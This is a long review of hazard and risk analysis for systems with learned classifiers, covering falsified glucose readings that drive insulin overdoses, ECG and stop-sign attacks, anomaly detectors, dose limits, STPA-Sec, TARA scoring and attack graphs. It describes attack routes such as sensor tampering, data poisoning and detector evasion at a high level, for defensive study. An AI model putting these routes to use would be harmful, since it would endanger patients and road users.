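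A doctor who knows the patient may question a sudden recommendation for more insulin. This is harder with a new patient or a rare procedure, when there is no history for comparison. Patients at home often have no supervision, and a false reading of 160 looks ordinary to them and is normal input for the model. Their best check is a finger-prick test, because it does not depend on the sensor. The attacker in the 2024 study could not change finger-prick results, so a patient who tested before injecting would probably have seen the discrepancy.

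Human approval does not always make a false reading less dangerous. A patient who trusts the reading of 160 may inject all 1.5 units at once. The app in GlucOS sets the pump's delivery rate for 30 minutes but recalculates it every five minutes. If it spread the 1.5 units evenly, the pump would deliver only 0.25 units before the app received a true reading and corrected the rate. To cause an overdose, an attacker would have to keep falsifying the readings, which is possible if they control the wireless link.

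Noticing the error after the dose still helps because the patient can eat sugar. GlucOS fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the patient if it predicts hypoglycaemia within 15 minutes. Six people who already had ordinary sensor alarms spent less time with low glucose when they used the system. But the warning depends on the same sensor, so an attacker who keeps the readings falsely high would prevent it.

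### Heart-rhythm classifiers

CardioLogs, another device in the survey, uses a neural network to detect irregular heart rhythms in recordings of the heart's electrical activity (electrocardiograms, or ECGs). Elnawawy and colleagues listed wrong and possibly fatal treatment as the worst-case outcome for the device. They found a published weakness in some portable ECG monitors that an attacker could exploit only from nearby. For the attack on the classifier, they cited *ECGadv*, in which Huangxun Chen and four colleagues (2020) altered ECGs to mislead a rhythm classifier. Elnawawy and colleagues did not try this attack on CardioLogs.

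CardioLogs gives its results to medical staff, who can also look at the recording. If the alteration is small, a cardiologist may still read the rhythm correctly and notice that the label is wrong. With a false glucose reading, by contrast, the person sees the same false number that the model receives. Staff review is a weaker safeguard for long recordings, since a heart beating 70 times a minute produces about 100,000 beats a day and staff are likely to look mainly at the parts the software has flagged. They will probably review a false alarm but may not see an irregular rhythm that the software missed.

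Research on other heart data does not fill the gap. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) altered heart rates and pacemaker rates, but the models predicted sepsis and death instead of classifying rhythms. The false pacemaker rates were between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest genuine value in the dataset was 130, so a simple upper limit would have detected them all.

### Screening the readings

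*ROAST* also extended the glucose attack to 12 patients and added white-box attacks, some of which were limited to changing a reading by at most 20 mg/dL. An earlier follow-up, *Learning from the Good Ones* by Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), had covered the six additional patients. Both studies again found that some patients were much easier to attack than others, but they are not independent replications because they came from the same group and used the same glucose model. They mainly evaluated how well anomaly detectors catch false readings, and did not measure doses or patients' glucose.

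The detectors check each reading before it reaches the forecasting model. They work least well for patients whose glucose is often high, because a false high reading looks normal for those patients. The 2025 study therefore trained detectors on the three patients who were hardest to attack instead of all 12. This raised the recall of a nearest-neighbour detector by a relative 27.5% but lowered its precision by 5%. MAD-GAN, a neural-network detector, caught every false reading with either training set.

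The broader tests in *ROAST* were less encouraging. The new training raised recall for the more vulnerable patients from 0.65 to 0.71, averaged over three medical datasets, four attacks and five detectors, so the detectors still missed 29% of the altered data. In one white-box test, the nearest-neighbour detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten alarms were false. A glucose sensor produces 288 readings a day, and a patient could soon tire of the false alarms.

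None of the attackers knew about the detector or tried to evade it. MAD-GAN had a perfect score, but it may do worse against attackers who know about it and try to evade it, as the water-plant detectors did when Erba and colleagues attacked them. Elnawawy and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Limiting the dose

Another safeguard limits what a wrong forecast can do. Venugopalan and colleagues reasoned that all correct dosing methods should deliver about the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, and differ mainly in timing. Their system runs a learned model alongside a simple controller that responds only to measured glucose and past doses. The learned model may run ahead of the simple one, but only by three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating. If $B$ is that amount per hour, the limit is

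$$\sum_{\text{last 3 hours}}\big(u_{\text{learned}}-u_{\text{simple}}\big)\le 3B,$$

where each $u$ is the insulin that one of the models would deliver in a time step. Someone who needs 0.8 units an hour could receive at most 2.4 units more than the simple controller would have given. Once the learned model has used up this allowance, the system reduces its doses to stay within the limit.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator. They simulated the attack by multiplying the learned model's doses by ten. The table shows the percentage of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The recommended minimum is 70%.

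| Controller | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 82.48% |
| Learned model, no limit | 88.44% |
| Learned model with limit | 86.84% |
| Tenfold overdose, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose with limit | 78.22% |

With the limit in place, glucose stayed in range most of the time during an attack that would otherwise probably have killed every patient. The limit had little downside when the model was not malicious. However, time in range is an incomplete measure of safety because it does not distinguish low glucose from high, and low glucose is the more urgent danger. Seven people have used the system in daily life, but the malicious model ran only in simulation.

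This protection works only if the sensor readings are accurate. If an attacker raises them, the simple controller also calculates too much insulin, and the limit rises with it. A second check stops the pump when glucose falls much faster than expected, but a falsely high reading would not show the fall. Venugopalan and colleagues' limit therefore protects against a compromised model but not against the attack in the 2024 study, which altered the readings.

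A fixed dose limit does not depend on the sensor, but it has to cover a long enough period. A limit of one unit every five minutes would still allow 12 units in an hour, so the attacker in *ReLUSyn* stays just below the limit and repeats the dose.

### Current US guidance

Since 29 March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable devices whose software could be vulnerable to attack to submit cybersecurity information when they apply for authorisation. The information includes plans for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. All 20 devices in the 2024 survey were on the market before the law took effect, so the survey cannot show how well it works.

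The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, explains how makers can meet these duties. Its recommendations, which are not binding, explicitly cover devices that contain AI. The FDA advises makers to assess each device as part of the larger system it operates in. A simple thermometer may need few protections when it has no connections, but it needs more when it is part of a safety-critical control loop. By this reasoning, the maker of a dosing app should also consider the glucose sensor and the wireless link, even if other companies supply them.

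Guidance specific to AI devices is less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still labeled "Not for implementation". Mitra and colleagues say it lists evasion and data poisoning among the threats. The draft also recommends that makers explain how they keep test data independent of training data, and that they assess risks from users misunderstanding a device's output. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing the draft a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

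## Hazard analysis for systems that contain a classifier, 2014–2026

Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm. Analysts list what could go wrong, preferably while the design can still change, and later estimate how likely each item is. A manufacturer that checks only its own dosing software will not find an attack that enters through another company's glucose sensor. Engineers developed the older methods for parts that break, but a classifier can work exactly as built and still give a dangerous label to an input that an attacker has chosen.

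### Failure-mode tables

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers record how each part of a system can fail, why, and what happens next. Part of the table for the imaginary water tank, in which a camera and a classifier monitor the level, might look like this.

| Part | Failure | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve | Sticks open | Corrosion | Tank overflows |
| Camera | Sends no picture | Loose cable | Controller loses track of the level |
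| Classifier | Labels a high level "normal" | Poor light | Inlet stays open until the next correct label |

The table lists the dangerous label, but the label's effect looks harmless because the engineer expects the next one, a second later, to be right. An attacker who tapes a doctored picture in front of the camera can make the error last 15 minutes while the valve, camera and classifier all work normally. An engineer could add a row for a false picture, but FMEA starts from broken parts, so the engineer has little reason to think of one. FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time, so the table would not show that a false picture floods the tank only if the float switch fails too.

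Elnawawy and colleagues criticised FMEA on similar grounds in their 2024 medical study. Engineers can use FMEA to assess a glucose meter or a phone separately, but it does not show how a weakness in either one affects the model's predictions.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. At an "or" branch the attacker needs only one of the options, and at an "and" branch they need all of them. For the tank, the top of the tree is

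$$\text{overflow}=\text{switch disabled}\ \textbf{and}\ (\text{false label for 15 minutes}\ \textbf{or}\ \text{forged "open" command}).$$

The false label has its own branches, such as a doctored picture, altered weights or an overwritten output. Attack trees therefore handle deliberate, combined actions better than FMEA does. This tree also shows that protecting the float switch blocks every route to an overflow.

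However, the tree contains only the goals and methods that its author thought of. An attacker could also leave a town without water by making the classifier answer "high" all day, but that goal needs a separate tree. A tree also doesn't represent feedback or changing state, so the 15 minutes in this one apply to only one starting level. The entry "doctored picture" leaves out which pictures would fool the classifier and from how many angles.

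### From losses to causal scenarios

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards by examining how a system is controlled instead of starting from broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) traces the method to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who described accidents as the result of inadequate control within a system. In 2014, William Young and Leveson described a security version, STPA-Sec, in which analysts also consider causes that an attacker creates. Descriptions of the steps vary slightly.

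1. Analysts list the losses that nobody will accept, such as a death or a long power cut.
2. They identify the hazards that can lead to those losses.
3. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. People belong in it as well as machines.
4. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands (or missing commands) that lead to a hazard in some situation.
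5. They work out causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, then write constraints to prevent it.

For the fourth step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities to check for every control action: it may be missing, cause a hazard when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Analysts ignore existing safeguards at this stage so that they do not dismiss a dangerous action by relying on a safeguard that an attacker could also disable.

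STPA suits a classifier that works as built. Analysts can conclude that a "normal" label is dangerous if it persists while the tank fills, whether the cause is fog, a fault or a doctored picture. But they cannot tell from the diagram whether any picture would produce that label for long enough, because that depends on what the network has learned. *RL-STPA* argues that engineers must reinterpret the steps for learned controllers, because the method was designed around engineered components with clear functions. STPA also takes a lot of expert work. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), engineers use it mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation.

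### A generator-maintenance model

CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology contains a fictional assessment in which a company wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, using sensor readings and maintenance records. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The assessment requires reliable detection and rare false alarms, but the only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment too early if the model is wrong. CISA mentions unnecessary downtime and missed safety information elsewhere in the guidance.

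Suppose the company has three such generators and needs two of them at any time. The losses are injury, damage to a generator, loss of power and wasted money. There are three main hazards:

- a generator runs with a serious fault that nobody has noticed
- fewer than two generators are available
- the maintenance crew removes sound parts.

In the control structure, sensors send readings to a data archive, which the model uses to issue warnings to the operations team. The operations team decides when to stop a generator, and the crew repairs it. The model cannot stop a generator, so its only control action is the warning. The table applies the four possibilities to that warning.

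| Problem with the warning | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A bearing is wearing out, but the model reports a healthy generator | Generator runs with a serious fault |
| Given when not needed | The model predicts that a healthy generator will fail | Crew removes sound parts, or too few generators are available |
| Wrong time or order | The warning comes two days before the failure, too late to order parts | Generator runs with a serious fault, or too few are available |
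| Wrong duration | The warning disappears after a day, and the team cancels the repair | Generator runs with a serious fault |

The risk in the original assessment, early replacement, is only part of the second row.

An attacker could suppress a warning by changing the archived vibration readings of a failing bearing to normal values. The model would then correctly label the false readings as normal. The attacker could also alter old maintenance records so that past failures look like routine replacements, and the model never learns the early signs of failure. In the example, the company must protect stored and transmitted data and log changes, which should make both attacks harder. These measures would not stop someone who tampers with the sensor.

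The attacker would have to falsify 720 consecutive hourly readings to hide a fault for the full 30 days. A program in the archive could do this easily, but the crew would have a month to notice heat, noise or shaking. CISA recommends training staff to check a model's output against their own senses and other instruments. Staff would no longer make that check if the company saved money by inspecting only when the model issued a warning.

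An attacker who wants a power shortage could instead raise the readings of two healthy generators at a time of high demand. If the team stops both as a precaution, only one is left running and the site loses power. A cautious team would stop one at a time, but it might stop both at once if it received two urgent warnings.

The company's measurements might not reveal a suppressed warning. For a maintenance model of this kind, CISA suggests a statistical check for unusual predictions of downtime. A burst of false warnings would stand out, but a generator wrongly predicted to be healthy would look like any other healthy one. A model that never issued a warning might even meet the target for maintenance costs until a generator broke down.

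Analysts would turn these scenarios into constraints. For example, the crew must inspect each generator at fixed intervals whatever the model predicts, and the team must take an independent vibration reading before it stops a second generator or cancels a repair.

### How the usual methods compare

Elnawawy and colleagues (2024) compared FMEA with three methods from software security and checked which of five factors each method covers. STRIDE sorts threats into six types, DREAD rates them, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of software flaws.

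| Method | Factors covered | Factors not covered |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage, ease of attack, number of people affected, detectability | Ease of repair |
| FMEA | Damage, detectability | Ease of attack, number of people affected, ease of repair |
| CVSS | Damage, ease of attack | Number of people affected, detectability, ease of repair |
| STRIDE | Damage | All the others |

The comparison rests on the researchers' reading of each method and on one example, the attack on a glucose app. They did not have analysts try the methods and count the hazards each one found, and they did not assess attack trees or STPA-Sec. Some of the judgements are debatable. For instance, version 3 of CVSS includes an optional score for whether a fix is available.

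The example makes a stronger case than the table. Suppose an attacker can change readings from a glucose meter and can read, but not change, the commands sent to an insulin pump. The attacker can use those commands to choose false glucose readings that work with smaller changes. An analyst who scores each device separately would underestimate the danger, because read-only access to the pump looks like a minor problem on its own. STRIDE would classify every way of altering the readings as "tampering", without distinguishing between a forged radio message and interference with the sensor.

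The study also reported that over 80% of manufacturers of learning-based medical devices either gave no information about their security assessment or used inadequate methods. Another 12% used established techniques, which the researchers also considered insufficient, and 5% used methods of their own that outsiders could not judge.

### STPA-Sec for medical devices

The same research group and its partners then applied STPA-Sec to medical devices. Mitra and colleagues (2025) started from a control-structure template that analysts adapt to each device, and used two questionnaires to identify the technology in every connected part. For d-Nav, an app that calculates insulin doses, they chose dangerously low glucose as the hazard and "injecting excess insulin" as the unsafe control action. A language model then wrote a causal scenario in which an attacker gets into the patient's home network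 and changes glucose readings before they reach the dosing model.

The scenario's nine steps were partly out of order, since the attacker alters the reading in step five but calculates the false value in step six. The last three steps are consequences for the app, the pump and the patient, not actions by the attacker. Mitra and colleagues did not report how often such scenarios were wrong. They tested a separate tool that searches the research literature for attacks on the type of model a device uses, and it found relevant attacks for four of five devices.

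Past incidents can also suggest hazards. One study found more than 1,460 reports of adverse events involving learning-based devices from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Around 61% of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed detections. The reports show which wrong readings already reach patients, but they do not show how an attacker would behave, and the problems may not have come from the learned model.

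### SAMD and its error rates

In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated more of the analysis and measured the results. Their tool reads a device's documents to identify its technologies, then looks up the ten most recent published security flaws for each. A language model, GPT-4o, selects the flaws that could let someone feed false data to the device and writes an attack scenario for each. The researchers checked the selected flaws by hand and generated scenarios only for the relevant ones.

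| Device | Function | Flaws the tool selected | Relevant flaws | Scenarios accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | Bone density | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | Diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 | Embryo assessment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth | Pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 57 | 36 | 32 |

The tool found all 30 technologies mentioned in the documents, but none of the five sets of documents described the device's firmware or its sensitivity to electromagnetic interference, so the analysis left out two possible routes of attack. Hallajiyan and colleagues expect manufacturers to get better coverage from their own confidential specifications.

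Of the 57 flaws that the tool selected, 36 (63.2%) were relevant. The researchers also checked 22 of the 108 flaws it had rejected and found none that were relevant, but a sample of this size could easily have missed about a dozen relevant flaws among the 108. The limit of ten recent flaws per technology also leaves gaps. Of the 36 relevant flaws, 35 dated from 2025, whereas medical equipment often runs old software with old flaws.

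Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios. This figure averages the five devices' percentages, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 of 36, or 89%. If nobody had first removed the irrelevant flaws by hand, at most 32 of 57 scenarios (56%) would have been useful.

Two other language models checked whether each scenario's steps fitted the device and the known flaw, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. Nobody carried out the attacks or tested whether the false data would change the model's output, so an accepted scenario is plausible but still needs testing.

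The main benefit is speed. The researchers estimate that an analyst would need five and a half hours for IDx-DR and the tool about three minutes. Their own figures for the time per flaw give nearly nine minutes for the tool, which is still much faster. They recommend that a person review the results.

### Searching for the errors that cause a crash

Simulation can show whether a particular wrong label leads to harm, which a diagram cannot. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a way to search for such labels. Falsification means looking for a case that breaks a stated requirement. For an automatic emergency brake, the requirement was that the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero. Each simulated run gets a score, in effect the smallest distance reached, and a negative score means a crash.

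Trying every possible picture is hopeless, since a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible versions. The researchers therefore left the pictures out at first. They simulated the car with a perfect classifier and again with one that was always wrong. Let $U^+$ be the set of starting speeds and distances that are safe with the perfect classifier, and $U^-$ the set that are safe even with the wrong one. The classifier can make the difference between safety and a crash only in

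$$U_{\text{uncertain}}=U^+\setminus U^-,$$

the starting conditions that are in $U^+$ but not in $U^-$. Outside this region, the car either stops despite the wrong labels or crashes despite the right ones.

In the first simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), from up to 60 m away. Radar measured distances within 30 m. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier, which could put it into a warning mode. The researchers generated road pictures that varied only in the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested 1,000 combinations on AlexNet and found that it often missed a vehicle in the middle of the road. They then simulated starting conditions from the uncertain region.

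| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score with a missed vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No crash |

Moving the vehicle sideways in the picture so that AlexNet recognised it prevented the crashes at 27 and 31 mph. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the radar was already measuring the distance. An accuracy test would count both networks' misses equally.

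The exact boundary between crash and no crash depends on the simulated brake. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 m range by braking gently, at about 2.1 m/s². A system that braked as soon as its radar detected the vehicle would therefore avoid this crash even with a useless classifier. The result shows a weakness in this combination of classifier and braking rules, not in emergency brakes generally.

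In a second simulation, a small network had to recognise cows on the road. It was 95% accurate on its validation images. The researchers varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found groups of images that the network misclassified. Most of these images made the car hit the cow in the simulation.

Dreossi and colleagues looked for naturally occurring errors, not ones caused by stickers or other patterns designed to deceive. Their uncertain region is also useful against attackers, because it shows where a false label could matter before anyone works out how to produce one. But a label that keeps changing can do more damage than one that is always wrong. An attacker who switches a label back and forth might open and close a valve until the pressure surges burst a pipe, whereas a constantly wrong label would leave the valve in one position. As the researchers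 acknowledge, a search that finds no crash does not prove that none is possible.

### Later search tools

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues turned the approach into a general toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019). Engineers describe a range of scenes, and the toolkit simulates examples, checks each run against the requirement and uses the results to choose the next examples. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground using camera images. The researchers used a flight simulator to find conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, then retrained the network using their findings. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extended the toolkit to run many simulations at once and check several requirements together.

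Simulating realistic camera images is difficult, so some researchers do without them. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts six kinds of error into the output of a vehicle's perception software, just before the controller uses it. Engineers can then see which errors make the vehicle unsafe, whether a dirty lens or an attacker causes them. The method does not show whether an attacker could produce a given error in practice.

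*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the neural network with a table that gives the probability of each possible network output in each state of the system. Engineers can use the table to calculate the probability that the system stays safe. This works for ordinary errors but can badly underestimate the danger of an attack, because an attacker may be able to make a rare error happen in nearly every frame.

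Searching for failures has remained useful even where researchers want a proof of safety. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the possible starting conditions into small cells and first tests each cell with many simulated runs. This step took the least computation, and simple random sampling found most of the failures. Slower mathematical methods then handle the remaining cells. The simulated runs replace the camera and its network with a simplified model, so they cover an attacker's sticker only if that model can represent it.

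### Standards for road vehicles

Standards for carmakers cover some of this work and divide hazards by cause. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers broken hardware and faulty software in its 26262 series. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot recognise a sign against a low sun. A classifier fooled by a chosen input would also fit that description, but the published scope (ISO, 2022) excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The standard is still current, although ISO is reviewing it.

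In December 2024, ISO published the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. According to the contents of ISO's final draft, carmakers must derive safety requirements for the AI model, define the range of inputs it must handle, and limit how often it produces inadequate outputs. They must also analyse their data for safety problems, test the model separately and as part of the system, and use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

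The three causes listed in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 are all accidental, but unlike ISO 21448, the scope does not exclude deliberate attack. The trade publication Automotive IQ, in *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, reports that the specification does address cybersecurity. Even so, a carmaker could address those causes thoroughly without considering an attacker who chooses the worst possible input. Carmakers deal with attacks mainly under separate cybersecurity standards.

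A stop sign altered with stickers fits awkwardly into the division between safety and security. The attacker does not break into a computer or misuse the car, and the classifier may give the sign the same label as one partly covered by snow. The safety team's work on snow would show how far away the car must recognise the sign to stop in time. The security team needs that distance to judge whether a sticker is dangerous, but will have it only if the two teams share their analyses.

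## Estimating how likely and how severe an attack is, 2021–2026

Hazard analysis gives a carmaker or plant operator a long list of things that could go wrong. To decide which to fix first, analysts estimate how much harm each one would do and how easily an attacker could cause it. Carmakers have had a common procedure for this since 2021. Researchers have tried to extend such estimates to learned models and multi-step attacks, but nobody has the data to say how often attacks on classifiers will happen.

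### The ISO/SAE 21434 rating

ISO/SAE 21434 is a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. According to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, it covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from concept to decommissioning. It does not apply to water plants or insulin pumps, though the same reasoning would work there.

The standard's method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes. Analysts list the assets to protect and the ways an attacker could compromise them, and rate the impact. They then trace the possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

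Analysts rate an attack's impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate ratings for safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, the standard for broken hardware and faulty software. A crash that could kill is therefore rated severe whether a loose wire or an attacker's sticker causes it.

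Feasibility ratings range from very low to high, and a high rating means that the attack takes little effort. The standard does not prescribe a rating method but gives three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five obstacles to the attack.

| Obstacle | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several experts) |
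| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (strictly confidential) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of purpose-built equipment) |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and above 24 very low. A quicker method uses the exploitability part of CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. The quickest considers only how close the attacker has to get, and gives remote attacks the highest rating. That method fits sticker attacks badly, because the attacker must touch the sign but never goes near the car's electronics.

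None of these methods estimates a probability. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, explains that attackers choose the path that takes the least effort rather than acting at random, so the rating measures the effort an attack requires. Where several paths lead to the same outcome, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one.

In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium and 3 at low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists two other combinations that give 3, major impact with medium feasibility and moderate impact with high feasibility. Analysts can also use a formula,

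$$R=1+I\cdot F,$$

in which impact $I$ and feasibility $F$ each run from 0 to 2.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) applies the scheme to an attack on lane keeping that needs no model of the vehicle. The attack scores 8 points, so its feasibility is rated high. If the attacker needed such a model, the score would be 13 points higher and feasibility would drop two levels to low. For a severe impact, this would lower the risk value from 5 to 3.

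The paper also found that the rating does not account for whether a detector would catch an attack. As a result, four cruder attacks, including replaying old messages and blocking communication, also received a 5. The paper therefore adds a factor for evading detection to the formula.

### Rating a hidden stop sign

The scheme also doesn't include success rates, which matters for classifiers. In 2023, Ningfei Wang and colleagues found that stickers hid a stop sign from a detector in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car still stopped at the sign every time. An analyst working from the 71.2% figure might rate the attack by combining the effort needed to fool the detector with the impact of the crash that could follow. The table compares this rating with one for making a production car run the sign, using invented scores on the standard's scale.

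| Obstacle | Detector misses the sign | Production car runs the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A week (1) | A month (4) |
| Expertise | Proficient (3) | Expert (6) |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (0) | Confidential (7) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Specialised (4) |
| Total | 5 | 22 |
| Feasibility | High | Low |
| Risk value with severe impact | 5 | 3 |

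The risk value is lower because the attack takes more work. The attacker has to keep the sign hidden until the car can no longer stop in time, which probably requires knowledge of the carmaker's detector and a car to practise on.

A single judgement can change the result. If the analyst rates the detector's internals "restricted" (3 points) instead of "confidential" (7), the total falls to 18 and the risk value rises to 4. If the work takes two months instead of one, time alone scores 17 and feasibility becomes very low.

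An analyst could instead leave the effort unchanged and add a success factor, much as the lane-keeping paper does for evasion. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the car runs the sign, so that $R=1+I\cdot F\cdot q$. With severe impact and high feasibility, $I\cdot F$ is 4. Using the 71.2% of missed frames as $q$ would give a risk value of 3.8, but the car never ran the sign, so $q$ should be 0 and the risk value 1. Ten trials without a violation are also compatible with a true rate of 26%, which would give 2.0. The redesigned stickers made the car run the sign in every trial at 25 mph, so their risk value is 5. An analyst should use either the extra points or the success factor, since using both would count the same difficulty twice.

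Rating the whole system can also change which attack looks worse. False signs appeared on the displays of two production cars in 97% of runs, so an analyst might rate their feasibility as high. The risk value is then 3, the same as for the hidden sign in the table, if an unnecessary stop has a moderate impact, and 4 if the impact is major because a following car might hit the stopped car from behind.

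A low attack success rate does not always mean a low risk, because many cars pass the same sign. If each of 300 cars had an independent 1% chance of missing the sign, the chance that at least one would miss it is 95%. But cars with the same software would tend to miss the sign or detect it together. In the 2025 tests on four production cars, for example, every successful run fooled the same model's stop-sign function, so the overall success rate of 6.7% understates the success rate against that model.

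Few researchers have rated attacks on driving software in this way. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues applied TARA to a vehicle's perception system and included attacks on traffic signs. Grosse and colleagues assessed how exposed driving software is to published attacks and how severe the consequences would be, but did not complete a TARA.

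### Attack graphs for systems that learn

An analyst can score a single attack path by hand, but scoring becomes harder when a model retrains on data from a company network, because an attacker might combine an ordinary break-in with an attack on the model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find and score such combinations automatically.

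Eight experts in security and machine learning first judged what makes an attack severe by comparing two attributes at a time on a nine-level scale. In one comparison, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor measures. Experts whose answers contradicted one another had to revise them. Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong.

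The experts considered the deployed model's file the hardest for an attacker to obtain. They thought similar data and sensor access were easy to get. Evasion attacks that need only the model's outputs therefore ranked among the most severe, while poisoning ranked low because it requires write access to the training data.

The experts agreed strongly, but there were no incident records to check their opinions against. The "severity" score largely measures how easy an attack is, because it gave more weight to what the attacker needs than to the impact. The experts rated tampering above denial of service, which makes sense for many business systems. But in a control loop, a missing label can be as dangerous as a wrong one if a brake depends on it.

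Bitton and colleagues then extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs. MulVAL takes facts about a network, such as which server has a known flaw and which machines can connect to it, and applies rules to find every chain of steps that leads to an attacker's goal. It previously treated a training set like any other file, so its graphs could not show that someone who changes the file could also change a model's decisions. The extension adds facts about which data trains which model, how often the model retrains and who can query it. It also adds rules for attacks, such as that an attacker can poison a model only if they can write to its training data and the model will retrain on that data.

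Each weakness along a path receives a likelihood of 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on how easy it is to exploit. The program multiplies the likelihoods of steps that must all succeed. For independent alternatives, it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. The risk of a path is its likelihood multiplied by its impact.

The researchers demonstrated the method on an invented company network with a public prediction service. An attacker can query the service until they find an input that fools the model, with a likelihood of 0.61 and an impact of 0.33. Alternatively, they can break into the web server (0.71), use a flaw in the database (0.61) and poison the training data (0.35), with an impact of 0.66. The risks are

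$$0.61\times0.33\approx0.20\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.71\times0.61\times0.35\times0.66\approx0.10.$$

The method therefore prioritizes the evasion attack, although poisoning would have the greater impact. The chance that at least one of the two attack paths succeeds is 0.67. Repairing the web server would reduce it only to 0.61, while making the model resistant to the evasion attack would reduce it to 0.15. Blocking the attacker's queries would stop both attacks, because the poisoning attack also requires some access to the prediction service.

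However, the paper's example contradicts its printed rule, and the recommendation depends on which is used. The rule assigns a likelihood of 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, but the example assigns 0.35 to the poisoning attack, which performs badly. Under the printed rule, the poisoning path would have a risk of 0.203 and the evasion path 0.201, effectively a tie. The example probably reflects the intended rule, since an attack that works better should be more likely to succeed.

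The three likelihoods come from CVSS, which uses them as weights for ranking software flaws, so a risk of 0.20 does not mean one attack every five years. The demonstration stops at the model's wrong answer, but an engineer could extend the graph to a physical system by adding conditions, such as a disabled float switch on a water tank. However, the graph does not represent time, so it cannot distinguish a wrong label that lasts a second from one that lasts 15 minutes.

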